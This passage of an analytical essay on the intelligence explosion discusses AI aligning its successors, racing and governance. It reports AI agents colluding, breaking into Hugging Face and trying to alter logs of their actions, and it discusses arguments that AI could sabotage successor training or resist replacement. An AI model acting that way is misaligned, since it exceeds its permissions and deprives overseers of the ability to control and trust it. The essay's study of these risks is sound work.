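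A milder version of the training, in which the student wrote the responses instead of the teacher, raised compliance to about half with the cue "Excellent". In another version, Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64% even though a simulated user praised the model for refusing. Randomly chosen harmless requests caused no problem, but with harmless requests that Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected to cause one, compliance reached 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4.

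The models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so a company that tested only ability would have missed the change. In tests across model sizes, larger models deteriorated more. These results are a counterexample to the idea that a model that starts out well behaved will tend to stay that way when it trains itself.

But the figures come from the stage of training where the models did worst, and a company that tested refusals after every round would have noticed the problem long before compliance reached 90%. The danger is greater for faults that have no ready test. It also applies to the fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found, because 74% of their methods used the model's own output. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Applying such a method once helped, but Chen and colleagues didn't test what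 happens if every generation applies it to the next.

### Whether current systems could start the chain

The argument depends on the first systems being aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) wrote in November 2025 that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about later ones. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said leading models become more aligned with every iteration. He doesn't think the field is ready to align AI that is smarter than people, but he is hopeful about building a human-level alignment researcher that people can trust.

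An incident in July 2026 made that trust harder to justify. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and accessed the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

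The agents didn't reliably do what their developers intended, which is enough to fail the test for an aligned first system, though the incident doesn't show that they had a secret long-term plan. It also weakens the argument that many copies of an AI can safely do alignment research together, since these agents cooperated in breaking the rules even though their developers had meant to keep them apart. The attempt to alter the records may be the most worrying part for a chain of successors, because people would depend on records like these to check whether an AI had trained its successor honestly.

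Chan and colleagues also cite reports from two other organisations. Anthropic reported three real-world incidents during its cybersecurity tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during testing. All of these happened in tests of hacking, where agents have powerful tools and a reason to look for weaknesses, so the same models may misbehave less often in ordinary research. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in only 2.4% of attempts, mostly in minor ways.

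Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If they are right, this weakens Leike's point about improvement with every iteration, because a model that behaves better in tests isn't necessarily more aligned if people can see less of what it is doing. It could also undermine the plan to begin with systems that people can still check, because the last generation they can check properly may arrive before AI is good enough to take over alignment research.

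### The missing experiment

No published experiment has followed a full chain of generations in which each AI aligns a more capable successor. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was one step, and Anthropic, not Sonnet 5, had made Opus 4.8 more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran many rounds, but their models didn't become more capable. *SAHOO* (2026) defines a measure of how far a system drifts from its original behaviour over repeated cycles of improvement, but it improves the system with new prompts instead of having it build a successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether safeguards last over longer series of updates.

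Researchers could test this on a small scale now. They could take a family of open models in five or six sizes, align the smallest themselves, and let each model align the next largest without human corrections. They would then measure every model with tests that none of the others had seen. They could also plant a fault in the first model to see whether later generations remove it, preserve it or make it worse.

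An experiment in which each model aligns the next would give the first direct evidence on whether errors shrink or grow along the chain. It would not test the hardest part of the argument, because people could check every model in the experiment.

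## Whether aligned systems would be enough

If people align the first systems and each generation aligns the next, AI will reliably do what its developers or users intend. But those people may still have too little time to decide well or feel pressure from rivals to cut corners, and some may intend harm.

### Work that AI speeds up less

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand and respond. The size of the gap depends on how much of the protective work a computer can do.

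Aligned AI can do a lot in computer security. An attacker's AI can search a program for flaws, but a defender's AI can search the same program and write fixes. Chan and colleagues think the two sides could keep pace, although people can still slow the defence. A hospital might take weeks to install a fix that an AI wrote in an hour.

AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. Suppose an attacker needs 50 weeks to design a virus, and a vaccine takes 10 weeks to design and 40 weeks to make and distribute. If AI makes design ten times faster, the virus takes 5 weeks and the vaccine takes 41.

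Political decisions may be just as hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the past hundred years of change squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. The speedup is like keeping technology at its usual pace but letting everybody be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

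Aligned AI could speed up safety work too, especially alignment research, where most of the experiments run on computers. It could also advise governments, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions. But people would still have to read the advice and act on it. If AI progress is ten times as fast as before, then in the two months a safety board takes to approve a new system, AI will advance as much as it used to in 20 months.

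Governments may also be slow to use AI help. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. This problem would be much easier to fix before an intelligence explosion than during one.

### Racing against less careful developers

Aligning each successor takes time, and a rival may skip that step. Suppose two companies each need three months to build a new generation, and one spends a further month aligning it while the other doesn't. The careful company would lose a six-month lead after six generations, or two years, and a one-month lead after a single generation.

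MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways competition could lower standards across an industry. The least careful developers may pull ahead and gain influence, and more careful ones may relax their own rules to keep up. This pressure is weaker where safety also helps sell the product. They expect users in an open market to prefer honest and reliable models, so some alignment work should pay for itself. But checking for a rare fault that customers would never notice won't pay for itself this way.

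A faster takeoff makes a given lead more valuable. Suppose a company's AI doubles in capability after six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A second company follows the same path three months behind. After nine months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's. Just over two months later, it is nearly five times as capable. But if the leader then stops for three months to check its system, it loses the whole lead.

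A long lead gives a developer time for alignment, while a short lead in a fast takeoff gives it almost none. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. The lead could be longer, since companies may have better models they haven't released, but a developer that wants a year to align a system can't count on having that much time.

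MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country, such as the United States with its allies, could build a big enough lead to slow down during the most dangerous period. But building such a lead looks a lot like racing. Chan and colleagues warn that a rival could be tempted to attack first if it expects the leader to turn a small advantage in AI into a decisive military one. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the leader promise in advance to share power and benefits. They think this would serve the leader's own interests, because a guaranteed 80% of a vastly richer world is worth more to it than an 80% chance of everything. They admit that making the promise credible would be very hard.

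### Obedient AI and the people who control it

A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. AI that reliably obeys the dictator could replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could make dictatorships more stable and coups easier, including coups by elected leaders or by the companies that build automated armies. A person who plants a hidden instruction in military AI might not need an army of their own to stage a coup.

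They expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover should be easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power. Better alignment makes the first danger worse in one respect, because a perfectly obedient system would more reliably help people seize power.

The same obedience would help people who want to kill people rather than rule them. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention engineered diseases and swarms of tiny armed drones. They estimate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Developers could train models to refuse such requests, and a model that refuses a terrorist can still be aligned with its developer. But this protects people only if every developer with a capable enough model does it and nobody steals a model and removes the training.

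*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay with a long discussion beneath it, follows the problem of many owners to a bleak conclusion:

1. The first human-level systems will probably follow orders, because their owners like power and because obedience seems easier to train than good values.
2. If takeoff is fairly slow, no owner will be able to stop everyone else from building such systems without great risk or bloodshed.
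3. The number of people who control AI capable of improving itself will therefore grow.
4. Somebody will order an AI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and attack. Whoever does this first will probably win.
5. Decent people will hesitate to give that order, so the winner is likely to be somebody ruthless.

The risk of an attack grows with the number of owners. If each has a 1% chance of ordering one in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred. The essay compares this to nuclear weapons, which the world has survived so far with only nine countries holding them.

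A commenter objected that if the first attack usually wins, a well-meaning owner could also strike first and stop dangerous AI from spreading, which casts doubt on step 2. The reply was that this might be possible but very bloody, and that the worst owner might do it instead of the best. After the discussion, the essay's conclusion changed to say that the first groups to control such AI would probably see the danger and try to stop others from getting it, even at some risk. The essay expresses the hope that they would declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits.

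The fourth step is the most questionable because it assumes a hidden attacker can outgrow defenders who have far more chips and factories. If defence is easier than attack, or if governments can detect secret factories, having many owners is much less dangerous. But the vaccine example shows that defence can't be easier everywhere.

A fast takeoff increases the danger that one company or country ends up in control, while a slow one increases the danger from more people acquiring powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour giving many people access to AI advice while withholding dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon. They also want developers to decide in advance what a model should do when orders conflict, including how sure it must be that a president's order violates the constitution before it refuses.

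### What later AI could solve

Some people think alignment is the only problem that needs work now, because aligned superintelligence could solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems but not others.

| Problem | Leave it to later AI? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI would soon outdo anything people achieve now |
| Advanced nanotechnology, and technology that reshapes people's preferences | Mostly | Both will probably arrive late, though a few people should study them now |
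| Seizures of power, new weapons, and AI that distorts public debate | No | They may arrive before AI can help enough |
| Rights for digital minds, and ownership of resources in space | No | Early laws and habits may be hard to change |

Their best argument is that if a small group uses moderately capable AI to take over a country, superintelligence won't restore democracy, because that group will control it.

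Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so each could promise to respect the other if it wins. Once one has won, it has little reason to make that promise. Other preparations take years. Elections happen on a fixed schedule, and even a superintelligent adviser couldn't make countries negotiate and ratify a treaty in a week.

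The case for acting now is weaker for space resources, where it depends on guesses about how soon industry will spread beyond Earth and whether powerful countries would keep to an old treaty. Even there, MacAskill and Moorhouse would accept a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, which would leave the final decision until AI can help.

### Whether AI would want to slow down

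AI systems might have their own reasons to avoid an intelligence explosion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that superintelligence threatens people. The successor might have different goals, would be better at achieving them, and would compete for the same resources.

An AI that trains a successor with the same rewards it was trained on may not pass on its goals. Salib, a law professor, gives the example of an AI that people train to make paper clips. It learns to care about bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is quicker and learns to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is a disaster, because it doesn't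 care about bending metal.

Real AI systems do learn goals other than the ones they were rewarded for. In one experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, though half were useless.

Salib then says he expects an AI to first see the risk from a successor, then become able to improve itself, and finally learn to align a successor. His reason is that most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore pause at roughly human level until it knew how to build a successor safely, which would give people time to solve alignment themselves. If the AI could align a successor before it could improve itself, it wouldn't pause. But alignment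 would then be easier than improving AI, which people can already do, so they should be able to solve alignment soon.

Even a misaligned system could favour a pause because, as Carlsmith argued, it can't be sure that its successor would share its aims. It might try to persuade its developers to stop, or secretly spoil the next training run. Salib thinks several such systems could cooperate better than rival countries do, for example by showing one another their code, and could sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

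*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the more common view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Which side is right depends on what the AI would lose by waiting. Suppose the paper-clip AI could make 60 million clips by itself. A successor would make 100 million if it shared the AI's goal and none if it didn't. The AI should build the successor only if the chance of a shared goal is above 60%. But if people are about to replace the AI, and it would make only 5 million clips before then, any chance above 5% is enough. Competition could therefore lead even a cautious AI to take the risk.

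An AI could also choose safer improvements, such as faster chips or better tools. Salib replies that making better chips would take many visible steps in the real world, and that even a much faster mind might develop new priorities. The reply is convincing for a system that has to build a chip factory, but less so for one that only needs to make its existing code more efficient.

Experience since 2024 gives Salib's prediction little support. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and METR estimated that progress had sped up. This doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because Claude wasn't yet at human level in everything and was doing what people told it to do. Salib also warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level without its help.

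His argument has a problem in any case, because an aligned AI would probably obey if its developers insisted that it build a successor. The AI most likely to stop an intelligence explosion against its developers' wishes is one they have failed to align, and few people would want to depend on such an AI.

### Proposals to buy time

If neither competition nor AI itself is likely to slow an explosion, people would have to slow it deliberately. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues recommended that governments start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI workers. They would also report how they decide to give AI more authority, and what goes wrong. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or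 don't specify what to measure.

The number of reports alone could overwhelm regulators. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most weren't known to have caused real harm. Somebody has to work out which incidents matter, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear power plants.

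Their stronger measures would let governments limit the pace:

- Companies would need adequate safety measures, such as monitoring of automated research, before they could continue developing or using a system.
- A "speed limit" would cap how much capabilities could grow in a given period.
- Data centres would have a way to pause particular research without shutting everything down.
- Some research would have to take place on networks with no outside connection, so that an AI couldn't escape or copy itself elsewhere.

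A speed limit would deal directly with the race between careful and careless developers. If both companies in the earlier example had to wait an extra month for each generation, the careful one could use that month for alignment without falling behind. With a cap at twice the normal pace, ten years of progress would take at least five years.

But regulators would have to define the normal pace. METR estimates that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had in 2024 and most of 2025. A cap based on that earlier period would slow the company immediately, while one based on late 2026 would allow about twice as much progress. Companies could also make progress that benchmarks don't capture. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, so that people don't overlook a series of modest advances.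 One of their examples is AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, though people would still argue about what counts as half.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case that month in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can reveal that a company is going too fast, but they can't slow it down unless somebody has the authority to act on what they find.

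Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favoured one, which would increase the concentration of power that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse. Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. How much delay is worth accepting depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, so people who put that chance at 1% will reasonably accept less than people who put it at 30%.

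MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose starting the explosion earlier, so that it is less intense. If developers use up some of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left when AI takes over the research, and shortages of chips may slow progress sooner. But an earlier start leaves people less time to prepare beforehand, so it makes sense only if the slower explosion gives them more time than they lose.

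All these limits work poorly if only one country adopts them. A software explosion is also hard to see from outside, since it needs no new chips. Chan and colleagues therefore want countries to develop ways to verify an agreement before they need one. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a data centre has stopped a large training run, but it would be much harder to show that thousands of AI researchers weren't improving an algorithm on a small share of its chips.
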